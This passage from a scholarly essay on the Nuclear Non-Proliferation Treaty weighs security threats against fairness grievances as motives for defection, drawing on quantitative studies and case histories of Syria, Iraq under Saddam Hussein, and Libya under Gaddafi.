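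Some evidence suggests that threatened states held back from joining the treaty. A memo published by the Stanton Foundation (2019) cites a 2007 study by Way and Sasikumar, which found that countries facing security threats were unlikely to sign and countries in need of energy were likely to. The memo argues that this finding does not match the history of several states with advanced nuclear industries, and that it depends largely on including every country in the world, most of which could not have built a bomb anyway. If Way and Sasikumar are right, the treaty's members face fewer security threats than countries in general, which partly explains its good record.

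Selection also affects the evidence on resentment, because comparisons among treaty members leave out India, one of the most aggrieved governments. India objected to the treaty as discriminatory from the start and refused to join. Its nuclear weapons do not show whether resentment led it to build them, since it had also fought a war with China in 1962 and several with Pakistan.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for selection by estimating each state's general willingness to accept treaty commitments. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than non-members with similar preferences. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains its members, although the correction works only if a state's willingness to sign other agreements is a good guide to whether it wants a bomb. Kaplow (2015) built a comparable measure,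 a "nonproliferation score", reasoning that a state's participation in several related institutions reveals more about its preferences than treaty membership alone.

In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), Kaplow used data from 1968 to 2010 and found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. Kaplow's explanation is that each member will comply only as long as the others do, and that violations change its estimate of whether the others are complying.

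This correlation is consistent with Knopf's point about broken bargains, but it would also appear if governments that learned of secret programmes elsewhere were acting out of fear. It concerns cheating by other members, not the privileges of the five nuclear powers. Secrecy also makes it harder to argue that other members' cheating encouraged some of the main violations. Iraq's programme came to light in 1991, so its exposure cannot have encouraged Libya in the 1970s or Iran in the 1980s, though suspicion of Iraq may have.

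### Attempts to measure discontent

Treaty members make many official complaints at review conferences, which are held about every five years. In *Is the NPT unraveling?*, Barnum and Lo (2020) analysed governments' opening positions at these conferences with Wordfish, a program that places texts on a scale according to the words they contain. Their scale runs from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. They found little sign that the positions of the nuclear powers and the other members were moving further apart.

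A gap that hardly changes does not explain well why programmes start and stop. But the scale measures what governments emphasise, not how angry they are, and Barnum and Lo did not test whether a state's position on it predicts cheating. Their data also end before the recent deterioration. Hanson (2026), in *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that new developments have worsened the long-standing strains over inequality and disarmament to an unprecedented degree.

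Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, indirectly addressed the question by testing the link between disarmament and proliferation that Knopf had argued for. Kroenig found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and other states' exploration, pursuit or acquisition of nuclear weapons. He also found no relationship between arsenal size and votes on proliferation in the UN Security Council. The voting result is relevant to the claim that resentment weakens enforcement, although the five nuclear powers, which do not hold the grievance, have a third of the Council's seats.

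The test is weaker than its thousands of observations suggest. In any one year the American arsenal is the same size for every other country, so the comparison rests on 67 annual figures, and much else about the world changed over the same period. Knopf's objection that states care more about signs of intent than about numbers of warheads also applies here. *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* (2017) makes a different criticism, that Kroenig left out where the United States stations its forces. Foreign governments are more likely to confront American conventional power than its nuclear weapons, and so more likely to fear it. If that is right, Kroenig's result is evidence against resentment of the arsenal as a motive, but not against fear of the United States.

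The complaint about civilian technology has also been tested, though only roughly. If refusals of nuclear help pushed governments towards the bomb, generous help should make them less likely to seek it. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Kaplow and Robert Brown examined the IAEA's assistance projects since 1972 and found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. The causal direction is uncertain, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for such help. Either way, the finding does not support the idea that sharing more technology would have prevented the violations and withdrawals.

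### How many aggrieved members defected

Nobody seems to have counted how many members have complained that the treaty discriminates against them, but membership in the Non-Aligned Movement is a reasonable stand-in. According to a United Nations record of the 2022 review conference, Indonesia's delegate, speaking for the movement's treaty members, called on the nuclear powers to fulfil their legal obligation to disarm. Of the movement's roughly 120 member states, about 118 are among the treaty's roughly 186 non-nuclear members, with North Korea counted in both figures as a former treaty member.

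| | Non-aligned members (about 118) | Other non-nuclear members (about 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious weapons programme in breach of the treaty | 5, or 4% (Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran, Syria) | None |
| Any violation that IAEA staff reported to the Board | 6, or 5% (the same five and Egypt) | 2, or 3% (Romania, South Korea) |

The second row uses Findlay's list of eight states. By either measure, about 95 per cent of the members in the complaining group have no record of defection, so resentment alone is a very poor predictor of it. The true rate of defection among critics is probably lower still, because using membership of the Non-Aligned Movement as a stand-in for resentment misses many of them. Mexico, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand all press the nuclear powers hard on disarmament, and none is a full member of the movement.

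In the same table, all five states with serious programmes came from the aggrieved group. This is only weak evidence that grievance and serious programmes are connected, because five states drawn at random from all the non-nuclear members would all come from that group about one time in ten. Under the broader definition of a violation, the two groups hardly differ in how often they violated the treaty.

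Lack of a nuclear-armed protector could also explain any connection between the complaints and the cheating. A government without a protector has more reason to want its own bomb and more reason to object to other countries' bombs. The movement began as a grouping of states outside the Cold War alliances, and few of its members have a nuclear-armed protector. Japan, South Korea, Australia and most European members of NATO have one and do not belong to the movement.

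Many treaty members have had dangerous neighbours, and most of them, like most members with fairness grievances, have complied. There is no agreed list of threatened members, so the share that violated the treaty or withdrew can't be calculated exactly, but it is clearly well below one half.

### Threat and grievance together

Sorting a few states by both threat and grievance gives a clearer picture than either count. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) coded each possible proliferator for the threat it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and its protection from allies. The table below uses only the threat, before any ally's help, so that the effect of alliances can be considered afterwards. A grievance counts as loud if the government regularly used international meetings to attack the treaty's inequality or the way others applied it.

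| | Loud grievance | Quiet grievance |
|---|---|---|
| High threat | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria (all defected) | South Korea and Japan (both stayed) |
| Low threat | Egypt since 1981, Indonesia and Mexico (all stayed) | Portugal and many others (stayed) |

Placing states in the table required judgement, and the states are selected examples, so the share of defectors in each box is not a meaningful statistic. The important finding is that no known defector falls in the box for low threat and loud grievance, which would contain dozens of states if the table were complete.

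Syria joined the treaty in 1969. It fought Israel in 1967, 1973 and 1982, and Israel has held the Golan Heights since the 1967 war. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in the eastern desert. The United States identified the building as a reactor built with North Korean help and suited to producing plutonium. Syria denied this and cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and its Board found Syria in non-compliance.

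Syria never admitted to the project, so there is no official account of its motive. It did complain about Israel, and in 2003, while work on the reactor was under way, it circulated a draft Security Council resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Its diplomats may have believed in the proposal, used it as cover, or known nothing about the reactor. Syria's enmity with Israel, the territorial dispute between them and the project's secrecy all fit a security motive, but they don't rule out anger at the regional double standard, since that grievance was also about Israel.

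The vote on Syria is better evidence about enforcement. 31 Board members supported the finding against Iraq in 1991, but only 17 supported the later one against Syria, while six voted against it and eleven abstained. Russia and China both voted against it, so loyalty to a partner and rivalry with Washington explain part of the change. Sympathy among aggrieved states could explain only some of the rest.

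Egypt is the most instructive comparison because the danger it faced changed while the regional double standard did not. It signed the treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981, after a war with Israel in 1973 and a peace treaty in 1979. Israel kept its nuclear weapons throughout. If the double standard had been the main obstacle to ratification, peace should have made little difference. Egypt still complains about the double standard, and IAEA staff reported it for undeclared experiments in 2005, but it has not left the treaty or, as far as anyone knows, restarted a weapons programme. Peace also brought large amounts of American aid, which gave Egypt another reason to comply.

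Indonesia and Mexico have had no enemy that a nuclear weapon would help them deter. Mexico sponsored the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, and at the 1990 review conference its delegation led a group that blocked agreement because the nuclear powers would not commit to a test ban. Mexico still uses much the same method. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that, after the 2026 conference failed, Ireland issued a statement for itself, Mexico, Egypt, Brazil, New Zealand and South Africa that criticised the nuclear powers for showing too little flexibility. It was the third review conference in a row without an agreed outcome, and none of the six countries responded by threatening to leave the NPT.

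At the same conference, the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents, less than a year after the second finding of non-compliance, and the United States objected at length. The nomination shows how far sympathy for a violator can go, but the post is largely ceremonial, so Iran's supporters gave up very little by making the gesture. Flatoff and Kimball also report that many other governments, including Western ones, wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's breach.

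Japan and South Korea have not been entirely quiet. When Japan signed the treaty in 1970, its government declared that the discrimination in it should eventually end through the elimination of all nuclear weapons. South Korea had a long-standing complaint about reprocessing. At the 2026 conference, both complained that the final draft had dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently to satisfy Russia. They thought the treaty's members were too lenient with a violator, which is close to the opposite of what the non-aligned states say.

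### What alliances explain

Japan and South Korea face China and North Korea, and each has a defence treaty with the United States. None of the five defectors had comparable protection. The Soviet Union armed Iraq, Libya and Syria but never promised to defend them with nuclear weapons. North Korea did have treaties with Moscow and Beijing, but Debs and Monteiro group it with states whose allies were only loosely committed to them. This pattern fits the hazard models, in which a great power's guarantee lowers the chance of a programme.

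South Korea's history shows that a treaty alone is not enough to stop a weapons programme. After President Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops in 1971, Park's government began a secret weapons programme. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, under American pressure, and soon afterwards gave up buying a French reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium. South Korea still faced a threat from the North and had no new reason to think the treaty fair, but Washington had made its protection conditional, much as Gerzhoy found in the West German case.

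Using data from 1945 to 2012, Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool* that cooperative offers that include lasting peacetime commitments are the most effective way to roll back nuclear programmes, and that coercion sometimes works but often provokes more proliferation. The South Korean case does not fit neatly into either category, because the United States combined a lasting commitment with a threat to end it.

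Alliances also help to explain which governments complain. A government that relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence would find it awkward to denounce them. The states listed in the table as not complaining are therefore largely protected states, and they may comply only because they are protected, not because they accept the treaty's terms.

Separating security motives from fairness grievances would require comparing treaty members that faced grave danger without a nuclear-armed ally but differed in how unfair they thought the treaty was. Ukraine is one of the few candidates. It had no such ally when Russia invaded in 2022. It also had a strong grievance, because Russia had promised in 1994 to respect its borders as part of the deal in which Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil. Ukraine has remained in the treaty, so even danger and grievance together do not always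 lead to defection. However, it also depended on Western arms, which a bomb programme would have put at risk.

A threatened, unprotected member that had no quarrel with the treaty would be even more useful. Such states are hard to find, partly because a government in that position soon develops a grievance. States can also complain more loudly because they were caught. Sanctions and air strikes gave Iran new grievances long after its secret work began. Libya's place in the table depends on the date used, because it sought a bomb in the 1970s, before its worst clashes with the United States. If it were moved to the lower row, it would be the table's only defector with a loud grievance and no grave threat. The right reading of Libya, and of the other states, depends on what their leaders feared and wanted at the time.

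## Iraq: captured records and the testimony of scientists

Saddam Hussein recorded many of his own meetings. When US-led forces overthrew him in 2003, they captured the recordings along with millions of other government records, which allowed scholars to study how he talked about nuclear weapons in private. Saddam headed Iraq's atomic energy committee from 1973, became president in July 1979 and made the important decisions himself. His private remarks to advisers are therefore better evidence of Iraq's motives than diplomats' speeches.

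### What survives and what is missing

*A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) contains translated extracts from the recordings. Other evidence includes Iraqi military documents that US forces captured in the 1991 Gulf War, among them a manual on fighting with nuclear weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, questioned Saddam and his senior officials. Its 2004 report is known as the Duelfer report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. Several of Iraq's nuclear scientists have also written memoirs or given long interviews.

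But Woods and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of the papers on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons survived, because Iraqi officials spent twelve years hiding and destroying them. By the late 1990s the officials were routinely destroying even old papers, in case UN inspectors mistook them for current ones. Cigar (2011), in *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision*, found no national strategy document that sets out what the bomb was for. Saddam preferred to give orders on such matters orally, and his interrogators seem never to have asked how he had thought of using nuclear weapons. So if a motive doesn't appear in the surviving records, that is only weak evidence that nobody had it.

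Saddam's advisers were not free to contradict him. Cigar notes that Saddam had his health minister executed for showing less than full support during the war with Iran. The scientists knew far more about what they were building than about why, and their accounts tend to serve their own interests. Jafar Diya Jafar, who directed the programme, says that Iraq turned to weapons only after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, which makes the earlier work look innocent. Husayn al-Shahristani, who objected to the bomb and spent more than ten years in prison, says that the change came in 1979, when Saddam took full power.

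### A bomb as cover for a conventional war

In June 1978 Saddam told a group of military officials that the Arabs needed "the atom" to fight Israel. Without it, he said, they would have to halt any attack as soon as Israel threatened a nuclear strike. If they had it, they could make the same threat in return and keep fighting with conventional armies.

Saddam described such a war to senior members of his Ba'ath Party on 27 March 1979, the day after Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty. Iraq and Syria, perhaps with Jordan, would fight for twelve months and be ready to lose 50,000 men. They would advance slowly over the Golan Heights. Iraq would get "one weapon" from the Soviet Union and use it only if Israel attacked civilian targets in Iraq or Syria. Saddam cared less about the ground gained than about the enthusiasm each advance would arouse among Arabs everywhere. He expected the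 United States to threaten the armies with an atomic bomb when they overlooked the Sea of Galilee. They would then stop but not withdraw.

In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) conclude from captured Iraqi records that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes. He thought they would make Iraq safer, but he chiefly wanted them to cancel out Israel's nuclear threats so that larger Arab armies could drive Israel from the land it had occupied in 1967. Brands and Palkki argue that the case undermines the theory that states seek the bomb mainly for defence.

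If this account is right, a promise not to attack Iraq would not have removed Saddam's motive for seeking nuclear weapons. It might even have made his planned war against Israel easier, since Israel's ability to strike back was the obstacle. Peace terms that returned the occupied land would have met his stated aim, although he sometimes spoke of destroying Israel altogether.

The evidence for this reading is good but has limits. In the translated extract from 1979, Saddam does not say what the "one weapon" is. The 1978 speech makes a nuclear weapon by far the most likely meaning, and in late 1981 he recalled that Iraq had approached friendly countries early in 1979 for a weapon that would make Israel hesitate. He also told the meeting that the war would not come within five years, and he was speaking to angry men the day after Egypt had made peace. Brands's shorter essay, the Foreign Policy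 Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?*, concedes that he never explained how Iraq would supply an army so far away, or why Israel would not use its nuclear weapons as its enemies advanced. But poor planning does not prove that he was bluffing, since he invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 with little preparation.

Other testimony supports this conclusion. Al-Shahristani says that Saddam's half-brother Barzan, then head of intelligence, told him in 1980 that the bomb would let Iraq "redraw the map of the region". The army's manual of July 1988, already in its third edition, treats nuclear weapons much like very large artillery and contains model forms for requesting nuclear fire. These forms are useful only to an army that expects to have nuclear weapons itself. The manual also warns of Israeli nuclear strikes, so the army may have studied nuclear war partly because it expected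 to be a target.

There is also good evidence that Saddam feared a nuclear attack. In a recording from late 1981, he tells his ministers that one on Baghdad is a strong possibility, and the housing minister reports that 35 shelters are finished, each for 1,500 people. Saddam insists that a deterrent would protect Iraq and would not be a hostile act. The shelters show that he took the danger seriously, but not that his aims were defensive, because his 1979 plan also assumed that Israel would bomb Iraqi cities.

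Saddam's fears had some basis, since Israel had nuclear weapons and had just bombed Iraq's reactor, but they went well beyond the evidence. He predicted that Israel would teach Iran to use germ and chemical weapons, and he believed that *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, was a true account of Jewish aims. He probably would not have believed any assurance from Israel.

### Iran or Israel

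Many Iraqi officials, however, described Iran as the main enemy. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iran was the chief motive for Saddam's weapons policy, and all the senior officials considered it Iraq's principal enemy in the region. Balancing Israel and gaining status among Arabs were secondary motives. An American official gave a similar ranking in The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, with Iran first, Israel second and the United States third.

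The scientists and officers whom Cigar quotes disagree about why Iraq wanted a nuclear weapon. Wafiq al-Samarrai, who rose to head military intelligence, says that Iran's nuclear programme spurred Iraq's. Imad Khadduri, a nuclear scientist, says that the weapon was mainly meant to deter Israel, and that officials confirmed this in meetings held while Iranian rockets were landing nearby. Another scientist, Asad al-Khafaji, heard Saddam say in 1980 that Iraq would drop its bomb on Tel Aviv, but thought the real targets were Iran, the Gulf states and rebellious Iraqis.

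Part of the disagreement arises because the sources describe different periods. The Iraq Survey Group described Saddam's policy in his last years in power, when he hoped to rebuild his weapons once UN sanctions ended. By then Iraq had fought Iran for eight years, and Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's offensives and helped save his government. Iraq's army had also lost the Gulf War and was too weak to march on the Golan Heights. In 1979 the war with Iran had not begun, and Saddam's main concern could well have shifted from Israel in the 1970s to Iran in the 1990s. Iraqis in American custody also had a reason to name Iran ahead of Israel, because the United States was allied with Israel and also saw Iran as an enemy.

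Saddam's rivalry with Iran was partly about status. Lawrence Journal-World's *Saddam showed obsession* quotes the Duelfer report's finding that he saw nuclear programmes as a "symbol of prestige" and did not want to be "second to the Persians". This fits Hymans's description of oppositional nationalists, who fear an enemy and consider themselves at least its equal. This concern with status had little to do with the treaty, since Iran and Iraq were both non-nuclear-weapon states under it.

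### Whether Israel's strike created the programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards and had not started operating. Analysts have disagreed ever since about whether the attack stopped an Iraqi bomb or caused Iraq to start building one, and they took up the question again when Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

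Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak to provide experience it could use later, if it acquired a more suitable reactor without inspections, rather than to produce plutonium for bombs. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises her article, describes the nuclear programme before the attack as drifting, with political support for a weapons option "inconsistent at best".

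Saddam's recorded statements of 1978 and 1979 show that he wanted a bomb well before the attack. Cigar collects other early signs. In 1975 Saddam asked Moscow for a more advanced reactor but apparently refused the international controls that came with it. Iraq then turned to France. In June 1980, according to al-Shahristani, Barzan and the head of the nuclear agency visited him in prison and offered to free him if he would work on an atomic bomb. Soviet officials estimated before the attack that Iraq could build three bombs by 1983.

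Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion is compatible with most of this evidence, because a ruler may want a weapon for years before anyone organises the work. The offer to al-Shahristani suggests that the project still lacked people. The Soviet estimate concerned what Iraq could make from the reactor's plutonium, and it was probably too high. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) reports on declassified American papers which suggest that the reactor's European builders had quietly limited its military use. The early evidence does rule out the stronger claim that Iraq had peaceful intentions until Israel attacked. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a US intelligence assessment, similarly called the strike a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

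The attack did not make Iraq pursue the bomb steadily either. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer describes a more determined Saddam with a badly run programme. In 1985 Saddam's scientists promised a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, and nobody dared to tell him. They finally blamed the delays on another agency, but Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil ran it, and Saddam gave him the weapons programme. Kamil then broke Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment in Germany and elsewhere. Braut-Hegghammer writes in *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), an article for the political science site Good Authority, that Saddam's commitment rose and fell throughout, as did Gaddafi's in Libya, because wars and threats at home often took priority.

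The increase in Iraq's effort after June 1981 is still evidence about its motive. The treaty's terms had not changed, but Israel had just shown that it could destroy Iraq's most important nuclear plant, so fear is a good explanation for the increase. Anger could also have contributed, because the attack was a new example of unequal treatment.

### The crash programme of 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. A few days later Kamil told Jafar to work with Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge work, to produce a single bomb as fast as possible. They planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, which would have clearly breached Iraq's obligations. Obeidi saw the order as a sign of desperation. Kamil had misled Saddam about how close the programme was to a weapon. The Gulf War ended the attempt in January 1991.

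The aim was to keep Kuwait. Al-Samarrai says that Saddam wanted to delay the coalition gathering to expel him until he had a nuclear deterrent against it. Iraq faced attack only because it had annexed Kuwait, though Iraq's leaders may have seen the deterrent as self-defence.

The timing of the invasion of Kuwait is also evidence against a patient plan built around the bomb. Obeidi and al-Samarrai both thought that invading before the weapon was ready was a serious mistake. Estimates of how much longer Iraq needed range from six months to several years. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

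### Fairness in the same records

Saddam complained of unfairness, at least once in private. According to Jafar's memoir, soon after the strike on Osirak he asked bitterly why Israel could have nuclear weapons when the Arabs could not even have a research programme. On the same page, Jafar writes that Saddam told him in 1981 that nuclear weapons would deter attacks by Israel and by the states that protect it. Saddam may well have expressed both the grievance and the security motive in a single conversation.

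He made the claim more broadly in February 1990, when he told Ba'ath officials in the province of Babil that the Arabs had "the right to possess any weapon which their enemy has". The party taught this in a manual for its political officers in the army. In the same manual, it also claimed a right to use such weapons, or at least the chemical ones Iraq already had, against a nuclear-armed Israel.

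Both statements are about Israel. Neither mentions the five recognised nuclear powers or says that a fair treaty would treat all members alike. The right Saddam claimed depended on what an enemy had, so if Israel had had no nuclear weapons, it would not have entitled Iraq to any, however many the Americans and Russians kept. In the extracts from 1979 and late 1981, he speaks of the Soviet Union as a possible supplier and of the United States as a danger. In a June 1990 interview with an American journalist, he suggested that Washington might lend Iraq some nuclear bombs for the sake of peace. He seems to have objected less to a few states having nuclear weapons than to which countries could count on their help.

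The Iraqi press did carry complaints about the nuclear club itself. In May 1994 an article in the army's newspaper, under a headline about breaking the great powers' monopoly, praised India's bomb as proof of what the Third World could do without Western tutelage. An editorial in a newspaper run by Saddam's son Uday later argued that North Korea had every right to the technology that the United States had used on Japan. This is much closer to a complaint about the treaty's two tiers. But journalists wrote both pieces after inspectors had dismantled Iraq's programme, so they are poor evidence of why Saddam began it. The journalists also admired these countries for acquiring power and did not ask the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to give theirs up.

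The table puts the dated evidence in order.

| Date | Act or statement | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Saddam seeks a Soviet reactor and apparently refuses the controls | Not stated |
| June 1978 | Saddam says that the Arabs need "the atom" to fight Israel | Offensive security |
| March 1979 | Saddam describes a long war under the cover of "one weapon" | Offensive security |
| 1980 | Officials ask al-Shahristani to work on a bomb | Regional power |
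| June 1981 | After the strike, Saddam complains to Jafar about Israel's weapons | Regional double standard and deterrence |
| February 1990 | Saddam claims a right to any weapon the enemy has | Regional double standard |
| August 1990 | Kamil starts the crash programme | Keeping Kuwait |
| May 1994 | The army's newspaper praises India's bomb | The great powers' monopoly |

Saddam was talking about the military uses of a bomb at least three years before the first fairness complaint in this list. The Iraqis destroyed so many records that an earlier complaint could have been lost. Israel's arsenal also predated all of these statements, and resentment of it may have been part of Saddam's hostility from the start. He most likely wanted the bomb for war and deterrence and later used the double standard to justify it. The strike on Osirak may have added real anger to a decision he had largely made.

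In 1990 Saddam called for a Middle East without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This might have tested how much equality mattered to him, because it would have put Israel and its neighbours under the same rule. Cigar thinks Saddam may have been sincere, since the plan would have removed Israel's arsenal and left Iraq with the advantage, but that it was more likely publicity. Israel did not agree, so nobody learned whether Saddam would have kept his side. Even if he had, his motive would have been hard to identify, because removing Israel's nuclear weapons would have made the region fairer in his terms and also removed the main obstacle to the war he had described in 1979.

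The grievance was useful to Saddam, whatever part it played in his decision. Cigar describes lasting resentment of the regional double standard among Arab governments and the Arab public, and a ruler who produced an Arab bomb could expect to benefit from it. After the 1981 strike, Saudi Arabia's King Khalid reportedly offered to pay for a new reactor, but the French eventually refused to build it. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, said that Iraq deserved compensation and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, but Israel never did so.

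The IAEA Board's lopsided vote of 1991 showed that sympathy for Iraq as the victim of an attack did not extend to its secret programme. Iraq's government had not tried to defend the programme as an answer to an unfair treaty either. When Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz met the US secretary of state, James Baker, in January 1991, with the crash programme under way, he said that Iraq had signed the treaty and that inspectors constantly visited its "very humble installations".

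## Libya: interviews with officials and the end of the programme

Muammar Gaddafi left no known recordings like Saddam's. He ruled Libya from 1969 until rebels killed him in 2011. Researchers do not know what became of his government's papers, so they rely heavily on what officials said after the events. Braut-Hegghammer held the most valuable interviews in Libya in 2005 and 2006. She spoke to members of the team that had negotiated the end of the nuclear programme in 2003 and to others close to the decision, including Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam.

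These officials had reputations to protect, and Gaddafi was still in power when they spoke. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer recalls that they gave her two incompatible accounts. Some said that Libya had hardly had a programme and had got a lot for giving it up, which made the negotiators look clever. Saif al-Islam and other senior officials said that the programme had been a serious effort, which made Libya's rewards look small for what it had sacrificed. Saif al-Islam and Matuq Muhammad Matuq, the programme's last head, both thought Libya had been five years from the threshold of a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer calls that unrealistic, but the leadership may have believed it when it gave up the programme.

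The dates of individual steps are also uncertain, and less well established than the broad changes in Libya's motives. In 1984 Libya was in contact with Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology on the black market. In her chapter of *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013), Braut-Hegghammer writes that Khan made an offer and the Libyans declined it. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter about American and British pressure on Libya, the Libyans asked and Khan declined.

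### How the motive changed

Gaddafi's government began trying to buy a nuclear bomb soon after it took power in September 1969. His deputy, Abdessalam Jalloud, asked China for one in 1970, and Libya later tried Pakistan and India, but none of them would sell. Gaddafi told Libya's General People's Congress in 2004 that in those years nobody had considered where or against whom Libya might use the weapon. *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics* (Ndzana Ndzana, 2024) quotes a 2009 article in which Braut-Hegghammer similarly concludes that the regime wanted a regional and international role to match its ideological ambitions.

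Gaddafi had just given up the programme when he made that speech, so it suited him to describe the original decision as thoughtless. Ndzana Ndzana argues that security mattered early on too, because the new rulers feared that Western governments would overthrow them and did not fully trust their own army. A bomb might protect Libya's huge territory without giving the generals more power. *They Will Laugh at Us* adds that Libya's leaders hoped to cancel Israel's nuclear deterrent so that Arab armies could attack, much as Saddam planned. But Israel did not threaten Libya directly, and Libya's worst clashes with the United States were still a decade away. The desire for standing best explains the first few years, though it was probably not the only motive.

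In 1973 Libya's leaders decided to develop the ability to make nuclear weapons at home. They thought Egypt had left a gap in Arab leadership after that year's war with Israel, and they had the oil revenue to try to fill it. Braut-Hegghammer also found that they resented the Arab governments that had gone to war without consulting them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to change this policy. In 1973 Libya tried to buy 20 calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 because the Soviet Union made that a condition of supplying a research reactor. From 1978 to 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate and declared only 1,000 tonnes to the IAEA. The French refusal may have annoyed Gaddafi, but it cannot have caused the programme, which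 had already begun with attempts to buy finished bombs.

Deterrence became more important in the 1980s. In April 1986 Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub used by American soldiers, and the United States responded with air strikes on Libya, hitting one of Gaddafi's homes. His Soviet partners did not protect him. Gaddafi said afterwards that the Arabs needed the atomic bomb to defend themselves, and in 1990 he said that missiles able to reach New York would have stopped others from thinking about an attack. A senior official told Braut-Hegghammer that the strikes had strengthened the regime's commitment to the project. Yet Libyan officials also described the project as "dwindling" in the 1980s, because foreign suppliers were refusing to sell and Libya had few trained people. The pace of the work is therefore a poor measure of how much Gaddafi wanted a bomb.

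From 1995 the programme was mainly meant to protect the regime if talks with the West failed. The United Nations had imposed sanctions in 1992 because Libya would not hand over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. At home Gaddafi faced attempted coups, an Islamist uprising and an assassination attempt. He let reformers seek better relations with the West while Matuq bought equipment from Khan. The largest order was for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for $100 million to $200 million. Braut-Hegghammer dates it to 1997, when Gaddafi was also signalling that he would settle the Lockerbie dispute. *They Will Laugh at Us* dates it to late 2001 or early 2002, after the September 11 attacks had made an American invasion easier to imagine.

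Ben Aessa (2014), in *Libyan foreign policy*, names deterrence and the wish to become a regional power as the core motives for the whole period. Both were present, but this account misses the change from ambition to fear over the three decades.

### Respect and equal rules

Of the four states, Libya is the strongest case for status as a motive. A government that wants status compares its rank with that of others, so honours can satisfy it even if the rules stay unequal. They would not settle a fairness grievance, in which a government compares the rules it faces with those for similar states and will be satisfied only if those rules, or their enforcement, change.

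If the treaty's members had accepted Libya as a sixth recognised nuclear power, Gaddafi would have had what he had wanted in 1970, but every other non-nuclear member would have had a stronger complaint about the treaty's two tiers. If the five recognised powers had disarmed instead, that complaint would have ended, and there would have been no group of recognised nuclear powers for Gaddafi to join. Disarmament might still have weakened his motive, because under Sagan's norms model the bomb would have lost some of its value as a symbol.

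Gaddafi's early conduct is consistent with a wish for status. He tried to buy a bomb from China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty, and there is no record that he objected to China having nuclear weapons. In 1973 he felt slighted by Arab governments that had no nuclear weapons. Libya started looking for a bomb five years before it ratified the treaty, so resentment of its obligations as a member cannot have started the search.

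### What Libya asked for in 2003

Libya had hinted in 1992 and 1999 that it would discuss its weapons, but the United States wanted to settle Lockerbie first. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the two disputes. The UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects, while the American sanctions would depend on its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999. In early 2003 Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence, and secret talks began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq.

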